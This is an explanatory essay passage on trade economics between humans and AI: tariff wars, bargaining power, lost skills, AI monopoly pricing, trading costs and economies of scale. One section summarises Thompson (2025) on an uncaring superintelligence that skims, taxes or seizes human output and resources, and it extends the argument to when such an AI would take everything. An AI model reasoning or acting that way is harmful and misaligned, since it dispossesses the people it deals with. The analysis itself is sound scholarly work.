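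The outcome of a tariff war depends on more than size. In simulations by Melatos and colleagues, a small country can beat a larger one if its people are much more willing to substitute one good for the other. In *Do big countries always win a tariff war?*, Kilolo (2018) finds that the outcome also depends on how much of each good people need to consume. Kilolo also notes that large economies have initiated most free trade agreements, which is puzzling if, as the original result implies, they prefer tariff wars.

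The larger side's gain from setting prices also shrinks relative to its income as it grows. Melatos and colleagues report a proof by the economist Constantinos Syropoulos that an infinitely large country has the same welfare per head under free trade, in a tariff war or with no trade at all. But McLaren shows that the larger country's optimum tariff does not shrink in the same way. A huge AI sector would gain very little, relative to its income, from imposing harsh terms on people, but harsh terms would still maximise its income.

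In all these results, ordinary producers compete and only governments have market power. *Strategic Trading and Ricardian Comparative Advantage* (Toraubally, 2022) instead assumes that every trader is large enough to affect prices. Countries may then specialise according to comparative advantage, but in another equilibrium each makes only the good it is relatively worse at. Nobody switches, because selling more of the expensive good would lower its price and buying more of the cheap one would raise it.

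### Splitting the gain by bargaining

If Germany acts as one buyer, England can act as one seller. At a price of 1.5, England loses nothing by refusing to trade, while Germany loses 250 yards of linen, so England has bargaining power.

A standard way to predict the outcome is John Nash's bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If each side values every extra yard of linen as much as the one before, they split the gain equally, whatever their sizes.

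| Who sets the price | Linen for a yard of cloth | England's gain (yards of linen) | Germany's gain (yards of linen) | Germany's gain as a share of its income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing German buyers | 2 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Two governments that split the gain | 1.75 | 125 | 125 | 0.6% |
| One German buyer | 1.5 | 0 | 250 | 1.25% |

If the talks in the middle row fail, England loses a seventh of its linen, while Germany loses 0.6 per cent of its income. If Germany were a hundred times larger, it would lose 0.006 per cent. This difference does not affect Nash's solution when both sides value linen in this way, but a side that loses so little if talks fail can hold out for more than half.

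The same is true of the bookkeepers and nurses. With 10,000 units of compute, trade between workers and the owners of compute produced a gain of 25. If the two sides split that gain equally, a breakdown in trade would cost workers 11 per cent of their income and the owners 0.5 per cent. With a million units, it would cost the owners 0.005 per cent. Workers would also have to bargain as a group to get even half.

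The split also depends on what happens if talks fail, which so far has meant no trade. If Germany can impose its tariff instead, it has 250 yards of linen without an agreement. Both countries could still gain from talks, because at a price of 1.5 the English keep some cloth that Germans value more. Selling about 67 more yards of cloth would make the two countries better off by about 18 yards of linen in total. If they split that equally, England would gain 9 yards from the talks instead of 125. McLaren says the small country in this position has to bribe the large one to give up its tariff, for example with concessions on pollution or military bases.

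### Specialising for a single partner

England can refuse a bad offer only if it can still make linen. In 1988 Canadians were debating a free trade agreement with the United States that either country could cancel on six months' notice. Marjorie Bowker, a retired judge, warned in a widely read pamphlet that Canada could not realistically cancel once its companies had rebuilt their factories and retrained their workers to serve American customers. The United States could then threaten to cancel whenever it wanted a concession.

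McLaren modeled this objection in a 1997 paper in the *American Economic Review*. In the model, workers must choose an industry before trade begins and can't change afterwards. If they expect their government to negotiate free trade, they all choose the export industry, because it will pay best. Each worker's choice barely affects the country's bargaining position, so nobody takes that effect into account. As McLaren puts it, the small country becomes dependent on the large one, "ruining its bargaining power".

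With Mill's costs and a vastly larger Germany, the model leaves England worse off than if it had never expected to trade. England arrives at the talks with no linen and 1,000 yards of cloth, worth 2,000 yards of linen at the German price. If the talks fail, Germany can set a tariff so high that the English give up 500 yards of cloth for almost no linen, and the cloth they keep is of little use to them on its own. Germany can therefore count on goods worth 1,000 yards of linen without an agreement, and the two sides split the other 1,000 evenly. England ends up with 125 yards of cloth and 250 of linen, instead of 500 and 750.

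England would do better if it expected a tariff war. About 43 per cent of its workers would then stay in linen, and people would live as well as they did without trade.

In this version of the model, people spend half their income on each good, and a country that has fully specialised keeps a quarter of the living standard that free trade would give it. Free trade multiplies living standards by the square root of the gain factor, so the country is better off than it would be without trade only if the gain factor is more than 16. If the goods are poorer substitutes than they are in this version, McLaren finds that the small country loses everything it has. The next table gives living standards as a multiple of what they would be without trade.

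| | Gain factor 1.33 (Mill's costs) | Gain factor 10 | Gain factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone specialises and buyers compete | 1.15 | 3.16 | 10.00 |
| People keep their old mix of work and buyers compete | 1.01 | 1.74 | 5.05 |
| Everyone specialises, then bargains with one large partner | 0.29 | 0.79 | 2.50 |

The middle column fits the example of software and care. Suppose everyone trains as a carer, and after a generation nobody can write software. As long as AI suppliers compete, people are about three times as well off as they would be without trade. If the AI side then began to act as a single actor, it could offer much less than the one unit of software that an hour of human work used to produce, and people would have to accept. The same problem would arise in farming, medicine and engineering if people stopped learning them because AI does them more cheaply.

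People who keep their old skills in use can always go back to living without trade, so their living standard can't fall below its no-trade level of 1. With Mill's costs, keeping those skills in use takes up nearly all the gain from trade, though with a gain factor of 10 people would still be 74 per cent better off than without trade.

McLaren shows that subsidizing the industry that competes with imports can make the small country better off, and suggests that trading with several large partners might also help. In the model, signing an agreement before workers choose their industries doesn't help, because both sides already expect free trade and a payment to the large country, so the large country has no reason to accept less.

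The result is so severe because workers can never switch back. If the English could return to making linen within a year, Germany could threaten them with at most one bad year. The outcome with AI would depend just as much on how quickly people could recover the skills it had taken over, and recovering surgery or chip-making could take decades.

### A monopolist that sells AI

An AI company can have this kind of power without buying human work, because it can raise the price of what it sells. In the earlier example, competition cut the price of translation from \$30 a page to \$10, the cost of the compute. A single AI supplier would maximise its profit by charging \$20.

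| Weekly gain or loss compared with no AI | Competing suppliers (\$10 a page) | One supplier (\$20 a page) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | +\$40,000 | +\$15,000 |
| Translators | −\$20,000 | −\$10,000 |
| AI supplier | 0 | +\$10,000 |
| Total | +\$20,000 | +\$15,000 |

Buyers and translators together gain \$20,000 a week when suppliers compete, but only \$5,000 when there is one supplier. Translators do better under the monopoly, though, because they can charge \$20 too. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) find a similar conflict in how an AI company with social aims should set its prices. A company that values welfare as well as profit should charge closer to cost, but one that mainly wants to avoid disrupting the labour market should, for a while, charge even more than a profit-maximising monopolist.

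*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) describes a case in which expensive AI usually hurts displaced workers as well. A small country buys AI from a foreign monopolist. Firms in one part of its economy can use AI to replace all their unskilled workers, who then look for jobs in the other part. Each additional worker there adds less to output than the last, so their wages fall. If the monopolist then raises its price a little, firms raise their own prices rather than rehire anyone, and the displaced workers' lower wages buy even less. The paper calls this "double harm".

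The monopolist charges each firm a fixed access fee, plus a usage fee for each unit the firm produces. It typically sets the two fees as high as it can without making firms prefer to hire people. Displaced workers limit these fees, because their falling wages make hiring them more attractive.

An access fee can shift profits from a country to a foreign AI supplier. Suppose an industry earns \$100 million a year above its running costs, and each firm pays the government a licence fee of \$1 million. New firms enter until there are 100, when licence fees take up all the earnings. If using AI costs each firm another \$250,000, the same earnings support only 80 firms. The government collects \$80 million instead of \$100 million, the AI supplier takes \$20 million, and consumers have fewer products to choose from.

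Athey and Scott Morton combine these effects in a formula for a country's welfare with AI, divided by its welfare without it:

(*m*₀/*m*₁)^*b* × (*F*/(*F* + *f*))^(*b*/(σ − 1)) × *Y*₁/*Y*₀.

The first term is the benefit of lower unit costs, which fall from *m*₀ to *m*₁ in industries that take a share *b* of spending. The second is the loss of variety. It depends on the licence fee *F*, the access fee *f* and σ, which measures how easily consumers switch between firms' products. The third is the change in national income, which excludes payments to the AI supplier. Suppose *b* is a half, σ is 5, AI lowers unit costs by 10 per cent and the access fee is a quarter of the licence fee. The first two terms then multiply to about 1.025, so the country is worse off with AI if its income falls by more than 2.4 per cent.

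The principle that a country can't lose from trade it is free to refuse doesn't apply here. It assumes that someone decides for the whole country, but each firm adopts AI if doing so is profitable, and ignores both the fall in other people's wages and the money that leaves the country. The principle also assumes that firms sell at cost, and these firms don't. In a simpler version of the model, where firms compete and sell at fixed world prices, cheaper AI always raises national income.

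A government that caps only one of the fees may achieve little. Suppose a firm would spend \$100 a unit on labour without AI, and \$40 a unit on skilled labour with it. With the access fee from the previous example, the firm would pay a usage fee of up to about \$54.60. If the government banned the access fee and wages stayed the same, the monopolist could raise the usage fee to \$60. Limiting both fees can raise national welfare, especially if displaced workers can find productive jobs elsewhere. Athey and Scott Morton caution that very strict limits might discourage companies from developing better AI.

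The model is also a reasonable approximation when the AI companies are domestic but pay their profits to a few people who spend little of the money in the country.

### Superintelligences with aims of their own

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks how an AI that doesn't care about people would treat them if they produced something it wanted, such as zinc. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. It buys if people can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it.

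Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that people can move to the territory of an equally strong rival. The AI may then take only part of what they produce, which Thompson calls skimming, because they would leave if it took everything. If there is no rival, a dominant AI may still take only part, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce much in future. Thompson calls this a tax.

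The condition is the same in both cases. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything now, *s* what it gets in each later period if it does so, and *T* what it gets each period by taking only part. It takes part if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period relative to this one. If *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20, it holds back as long as δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it could last indefinitely.

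The AI never trades in either case, because taking without paying is always more profitable. So competition between rival AIs, unlike competition between German merchants, limits how much each AI can take from people but doesn't make any of them pay.

In Thompson's last case, the AI does pay, even though it can deal with people only once and has no reason to preserve their future output. People produce only enough for themselves, leaving nothing worth stealing, so the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. It does so if the zinc, allowing for the delay, is worth at least as much to it as what it could do by ignoring people.

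Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI or escape from it and the AI is also impatient. But this assumes that *s* is smaller than *T*, meaning that the AI gets less in later periods if it ruins people than if it taxes them. That may be false if the AI could use their land and energy itself. If it could produce 80 a period with those resources, compared with 60 from taxing people, it would take everything however patient it was, and the more it valued the future, the more it would gain by doing so. Thompson argues that the AI has better uses for its computing power than producing zinc, but that supports leaving the work to people only if they don't occupy resources that are worth more to the AI than their output.

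### How competitive AI supply is now

In late 2026, people are buying AI from companies, not from superintelligences with their own territory, and recent prices look more like those of a competitive market than a monopoly. A monopolist that charged firms as much as they would otherwise spend on human workers would have had little reason to cut its prices as its costs fell, because wages have not collapsed. But Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given AI ability has fallen far faster than the price of compute, so suppliers must have passed on most of their efficiency gains. The premium for a new ability also seems to disappear quickly as rivals catch up.

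Open models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run, add to this pressure. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that these models could limit what the leading companies charge, and cite the arrival of the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that it is hard to stop others from catching up. If an open model can do what the best model did a year ago, nobody has to pay much more for those abilities than it costs to run the open model. The leading company can still charge a premium for what only its newest model can do.

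Competition is weaker elsewhere in the supply chain. Open models need chips too, and Nvidia dominates advanced chips, as Athey and Scott Morton point out. They also point to the few companies that control phone operating systems, office software and valuable data. H100 rents rose in 2026, although a chip shortage could cause this without a monopoly. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an analysis of company data, finds that sales tend to be more concentrated where AI innovation is. It also finds signs that generative AI creates opportunities for smaller firms.

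Low prices today are also weak evidence about later prices, since investors may be subsidising them. Athey and Scott Morton warn that a country could lose its ability to bargain over the price of AI if it lets AI displace production that is costly to rebuild. A company that has closed its translation department is in a similar position if its AI supplier doubles the price, unless another supplier offers the same service for less.

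## Trading costs and economies of scale

Even if AI suppliers compete, people may not receive the full gain from trade, because dealing with AI takes time and money. In his cloth and linen example, Mill assumed that exchange is free and that each country's unit costs stay the same however much it makes. When exchange is costly and the larger partner's costs set the price, the smaller side bears the whole cost of exchange. When unit costs change with how much is produced, either side can lose from trade.

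### Who pays for carriage

Mill concluded that no general rule determines how countries split the cost of carrying goods, just as none determines how they split the gain from trade. In his example, carrying each cargo costs as much as 1 yard of linen, and 10 yards of cloth would exchange for 17 yards of linen if carriage were free. If each country paid for carrying what it imports, Germans would give 18 yards of linen for 10 yards of cloth, and the English would receive 16. But trade might not balance at those prices. If it didn't, prices would move until it did, and one country would pay more of the cost.

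When the larger country's production pins the price, the smaller country bears the trading costs. In the example where Germany could make 20,000 yards of linen, a yard of cloth sells there for 2 yards of linen because Germans make most of their own cloth. Suppose a tenth of every cargo spoils at sea. England ships 500 yards of cloth, and the 450 that arrive sell for 900 yards of linen, of which 810 reach England. The English had 750 yards without trade, so they gain 60 yards, compared with 250 if nothing spoiled. Germany gives 900 yards of linen for the cloth and would have given up the same amount to make it at home, so the spoilage leaves it no worse off.

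England would bear the loss even if German merchants owned the ships. They can't sell cloth in Germany for more than 2 yards of linen, so they would offer less for it in England.

If trading costs take a share *t* of the goods in each direction, a gain factor of *F* becomes

*F*(1 − *t*)².

The trading-cost term is squared because the cost applies once to what the small side sells and again to what it buys. Trade still benefits the small side if the result is greater than 1.

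| Gain factor without trading costs | With 10% lost each way | With 30% lost each way | Loss each way that ends the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | No trade | No trade | 9% |
| 1.33 (Mill's costs) | 1.08 | No trade | 13% |
| 2 | 1.62 | No trade | 29% |
| 10 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 68% |
| 100 | 81 | 49 | 90% |

Carriage can take a different share of each good. In an example from Viner, a unit of wheat exchanges for 1 unit of copper within one country and 3 within the other. Carriage takes a tenth of the wheat and a sixth of the copper, which narrows the possible terms of trade from between 1 and 3 units of copper to between 1.2 and 2.7. If the wheat exporter were small, its gain factor would fall from 3 to 3 × 0.9 × 5/6, or 2.25. Viner instead uses a price between the limits, and carriage worsens the terms for both countries.

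Trading costs can severely reduce what poor countries earn when they sell at world prices. *Shipping Costs, Manufactured Exports, and Economic Growth* (Radelet and Sachs, 1998) describes a typical export factory that imports parts worth 60 per cent of its output and adds 30 per cent itself, mostly through its workers' labour. If shipping costs rise from 12 to 18 per cent, the factory pays more for its parts and receives less for its products, which removes about a third of the value it adds. Electronics factories rely even more on imported parts, so at shipping costs of 24 per cent they couldn't make a profit even if their workers were unpaid.

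### The cost of dealing with AI

Trade between people and AI has costs of its own. Someone has to explain the work, wait for it, check it and correct mistakes. Someone also has to accept legal liability if a mistake causes harm, and either buy insurance or charge for the risk.

Some of these costs grow with the amount of work. Suppose an hour of human care buys 10 units of software. If a fifth of the hour goes to taking instructions and keeping records for the buyer, and a fifth of the software's value goes to testing and repairs, the hour buys only 6.4 units of usable software.

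Like the electronics factory, people who add a little value to a lot of AI work are especially exposed to trading costs. A translator might buy an AI draft for \$60, improve it and sell it for \$100. If trading costs are 10 per cent of each amount, they total \$16, which is 40 per cent of the \$40 that the translator adds.

Other costs are the same for a job of any size. Suppose carers can earn \$20 an hour from AI-run businesses or \$5 elsewhere, and arranging each job costs \$60 in background checks, contracts and insurance. If the business deducts the \$60 from the carer's pay, a job has to last more than 4 hours to be worth taking. Over a 40-hour job, the same cost comes to \$1.50 an hour.

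Fixed costs can also rule out more jobs as AI improves, even if the gain factor stays the same. In the earlier example, an AI system could write 1,000 units of software or provide 100 units of care in an hour, so an hour of human care saved it 36 seconds. Suppose it spends 10 seconds arranging and checking each job. It could have written 2.8 units of software in that time, so it gives 7.2 units for an hour of care instead of 10.

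| AI's productivity | AI time saved by an hour of human care | Shortest job worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 36 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Ten times higher at both tasks | 3.6 seconds | 3 hours |
| A hundred times higher at both tasks | 0.36 seconds | 31 hours |

In the second row, the AI takes longer to arrange a one-hour job than to do it. The shortest worthwhile job would stay at 19 minutes if the AI also became faster at arranging jobs. It could probably write instructions and check results faster, but people would still take as long to read the instructions and ask questions. The AI could do something else while it waited, unless its other work depended on the answer.

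Longer or larger contracts would spread the fixed costs over more work. An AI-run business might hire a carer for a year, or pay an agency to handle a thousand carers under one agreement. Fixed costs therefore threaten odd jobs more than steady employment.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humans sometimes say that we don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this is not because ants have nothing to offer. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects away from crops or agree to leave our houses. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about \$3 if we paid them in sugar. Grace guesses that for \$5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, and they would have a larger advantage in places that people can't reach.

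Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. Ants may also lack the memory and stable identity to keep a promise. The gains from trade could be large, but we have no way to arrange it. AI can talk to people, so comparing humans to ants fails on the most important point. Grace concedes that the comparison also fails in a less reassuring way, because ants can do many things that humans can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything that humans can.

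Some readers replied that communication isn't enough for trade. People can train dogs and manage bees, but they rarely bargain with either. Beekeepers breed the bees they want, take the honey and replace it with cheaper syrup. One reader argued that trade with ants would also require that nobody could build a replacement that did the same work with fewer resources. Ants bred to eat less and accept a smaller share of the gain would count as a replacement. The reader predicted that a superintelligence could always build one for people.

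Comparative advantage answers part of this objection, but it doesn't cover the case where the machine needs the land and energy that people live on and its owner can take them. Bees and dogs fit that case because their owners control where they live and what they eat. Ants do show that an inability to communicate can be the only thing preventing a profitable trade, but being able to communicate doesn't guarantee a trade, as the example of domestic animals shows.

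Each side also has to trust the other to keep its word. Another reply to Grace suggested that some people would resent an AI's terms enough to sabotage the work. Suppose sabotage causes \$1,000 of damage in one of every hundred hours of care. If the AI could not tell in advance who would do it, it would deduct \$10 from every carer's \$20 hourly pay, including that of honest carers.

People would have the same problem if they could not rely on an AI to pay. At present a customer can sue the company behind an AI system, but an AI acting for itself would need some other way to make its promises believable. It could pay in advance or leave money with a third party. Breaking the work into small jobs would limit how much either side could lose, but they would incur the fixed cost again with each job.

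### When an industry shrinks

If Germany could make cloth more cheaply by making more of it, the price at which it traded would no longer be fixed. A country might also become worse at making something as trade reduced its output.

Graham's *Some Aspects of Protection Further Considered* (1923) argued that comparative advantage could be a bad guide to trade policy when output per worker depends on the size of an industry. Viner reworked Graham's example of a country that makes wheat and watches. The country has 400 workers. As more of them grow wheat, each grows less. As the watch industry shrinks, each remaining watchmaker makes fewer watches. Abroad, 4 units of wheat always buy 3.5 watches.

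| Workers growing wheat and making watches | Daily output per worker (wheat; watches) | The country consumes each day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200, without trade | 4; 3 | 800 wheat and 600 watches |
| 300 and 100, with trade | 3.5; 2 | 730 wheat and 480 watches |
| 399 and 1, with trade | 0.5; 0.25 | 79.5 wheat and 105.25 watches |

At first, a worker who makes 3 watches a day can instead grow 4 units of wheat and trade them for 3.5 watches. Once 100 workers have moved to wheat, a wheat grower can still get about 3.1 watches for a day's output, while a watchmaker makes only 2. Workers therefore keep moving even though the country gets poorer. Viner added the last row to show where Graham's reasoning would lead.

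Viner, drawing on a reply by the economist Frank Knight, argued that this could rarely happen. When the first 100 workers move from watchmaking to wheat, the country loses 400 watches, worth about 457 units of wheat, and gains only 250 units. If one company made all the watches, it would see the loss and keep its workers. Graham's result requires economies of scale that no single company controls, such as a pool of trained workers that every watchmaker can hire from. They must also depend on the size of the national industry. If they depend on the size of the world industry instead, a country keeps them when its own industry shrinks.

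Later work suggests the danger is even smaller for a tiny economy trading with a huge one. *Decreasing Costs in International Trade and Frank Graham's Argument for Protection* (Ethier, 1982) found that Graham's case applies to countries of roughly equal size, and that stronger economies of scale make that case less likely. *Protectionism and Increasing Returns with Comparative-Cost Disadvantage* (Ruffin and Ethier, 2011) explains that a country usually gains by giving up an industry in which it has higher costs. The foreign industry grows when it serves both countries, so its costs fall and buyers in both pay less.

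There is an exception when the cheaper producer can't supply everyone. Suppose people need 1,000 pages translated a day. Human translators can do them all for \$10 a page, but if they do only 500, training courses and specialist agencies close and the cost of human translation rises to \$16 a page. AI translates for less, but a shortage of chips limits it to 500 pages a day. Human translators do the rest at \$16 a page, and AI suppliers can charge nearly as much. Buyers pay up to \$6,000 a day more than before AI, and the AI suppliers keep the profit.

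In this example, the larger side loses by trading with a small, cheap supplier. If people face this problem with AI, they will probably face it early, while compute is scarce. Once AI could translate all 1,000 pages at its lower cost, competition would bring the price below \$10, and losing the human industry would no longer make translation more expensive.

Ruffin and Ethier describe another exception, in which an industry stays in a country with higher costs because it grew there first. A newcomer might have lower costs at full scale but be too small at first to match the established price. Suppose AI tutors cost \$12 an hour, while human tutors would cost \$10 if there were thousands of them and \$20 if there were only a few. Once people had stopped tutoring, no individual could profitably start again. A temporary subsidy could rebuild the profession, but people would need to know that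 human tutors would eventually be cheaper than AI.

Activities in which people learn from one another fit these cases best. Surgery, scientific research and publishing in a small language all need enough people to train newcomers and check one another's work. A job that one person can learn and do alone, such as basic cleaning, loses little when fewer people do it.

### The pull of the larger market

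When an industry has economies of scale, companies prefer to produce in one place and ship to the others. If shipping is costly, they tend to choose the place with the most customers. Suppose a factory sells 90 units a day in a large country and 10 in a small one, and it costs \$1 to send a unit abroad. Shipping costs \$10 a day if the factory is in the large country and \$90 if it is in the small one. To attract the factory, the small country would have to offer savings of more than \$80 a day, perhaps through lower wages.

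The same could happen if AI systems became the main customers for buildings, machines and software. Companies would design for them first, and would have to recover the development costs of products for people from a relatively small market. Growth in the rest of the economy doesn't make a treatment for a human disease cheaper to develop, although better AI could.

Quah (2024), however, finds that small nations are surprisingly successful economically, contrary to models in which prosperity depends on scale or diversity, and that trade is an important reason. A small country can specialise and reach an efficient scale by selling to foreign customers. People could do the same only if AI systems or their owners wanted something that people made.

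### When the productive country loses

Economies of scale can also make trade bad for the more productive country. *When Autarky Trumps Free and Costless Trade* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy 2025, forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*) shows that a country is better off without trade if its partner is unproductive enough. The unproductive partner still gains from trade.

In the model, every company makes its own variety of a product and has a fixed cost. People like variety, and new companies enter until none makes a profit. When trade opens, each company produces more, so there is room for fewer of them. People in the productive country lose some domestic varieties that they bought in large amounts, and gain foreign varieties so expensive that they buy only a little of each.

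The exchange is a bad one because when a product's price is close to the most somebody would pay, the little they buy is worth hardly more to them than it costs. Suppose nobody would pay more than \$10 for a unit of a product, and people buy one more unit each time its price falls by \$1. At \$5, they buy 5 units for \$25 and would have paid another \$12.50. At \$9.80, they buy a fifth of a unit for \$1.96 and would have paid only 2 cents more. If they spread their \$25 over about 13 foreign varieties priced at \$9.80 a unit, their benefit beyond what they pay falls from \$12.50 to about 26 cents.

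Buyers choose freely among the products on sale, but none of them takes into account that their combined purchases of imports drive out domestic varieties they would have preferred to keep. In the paper's main example, two countries differ only in productivity, and the more productive one would be better off without trade if its partner were less than about a fifth as productive.

The result requires a price above which people stop buying a product. In many trade models, people instead buy a tiny amount at any price, because the first units are extremely valuable. When both countries share preferences of this kind, Morgan and colleagues find that trade with a very unproductive partner makes the productive country better off. Their result also concerns a partner with a high cost per unit. If the partner instead has a high cost of starting a company, they find that trade can help.

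If AI is better at everything, people are the unproductive partner. In the model, the AI side, rather than people, would then have a reason to stop trading. For instance, the owners of compute might buy a few expensive handmade bowls or coats and so drive out some of the AI-made designs they use every day. But this harm shrinks as the unproductive country gets smaller relative to its partner, so a huge AI sector would gain little by shutting people out.

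The model applies to human products that are costly to make and that buyers could almost do without. It fits crafts, fashion and some entertainment better than care or bookkeeping, where buyers mostly want good work rather than another variety. Even in entertainment, it doesn't describe a live concert for which fans would pay twice the ticket price.

*Bad Trade* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, found that the start of trade can hurt both countries. When trading costs fall just far enough for trade to begin, each country imports only a little of each foreign variety and loses some of its own varieties. For similar countries, a further fall in costs reverses the damage, and free trade leaves both better off than no trade. If trade in varied products between people and AI followed this pattern, it could do the most harm when trading costs were just low enough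 for trade to occur.
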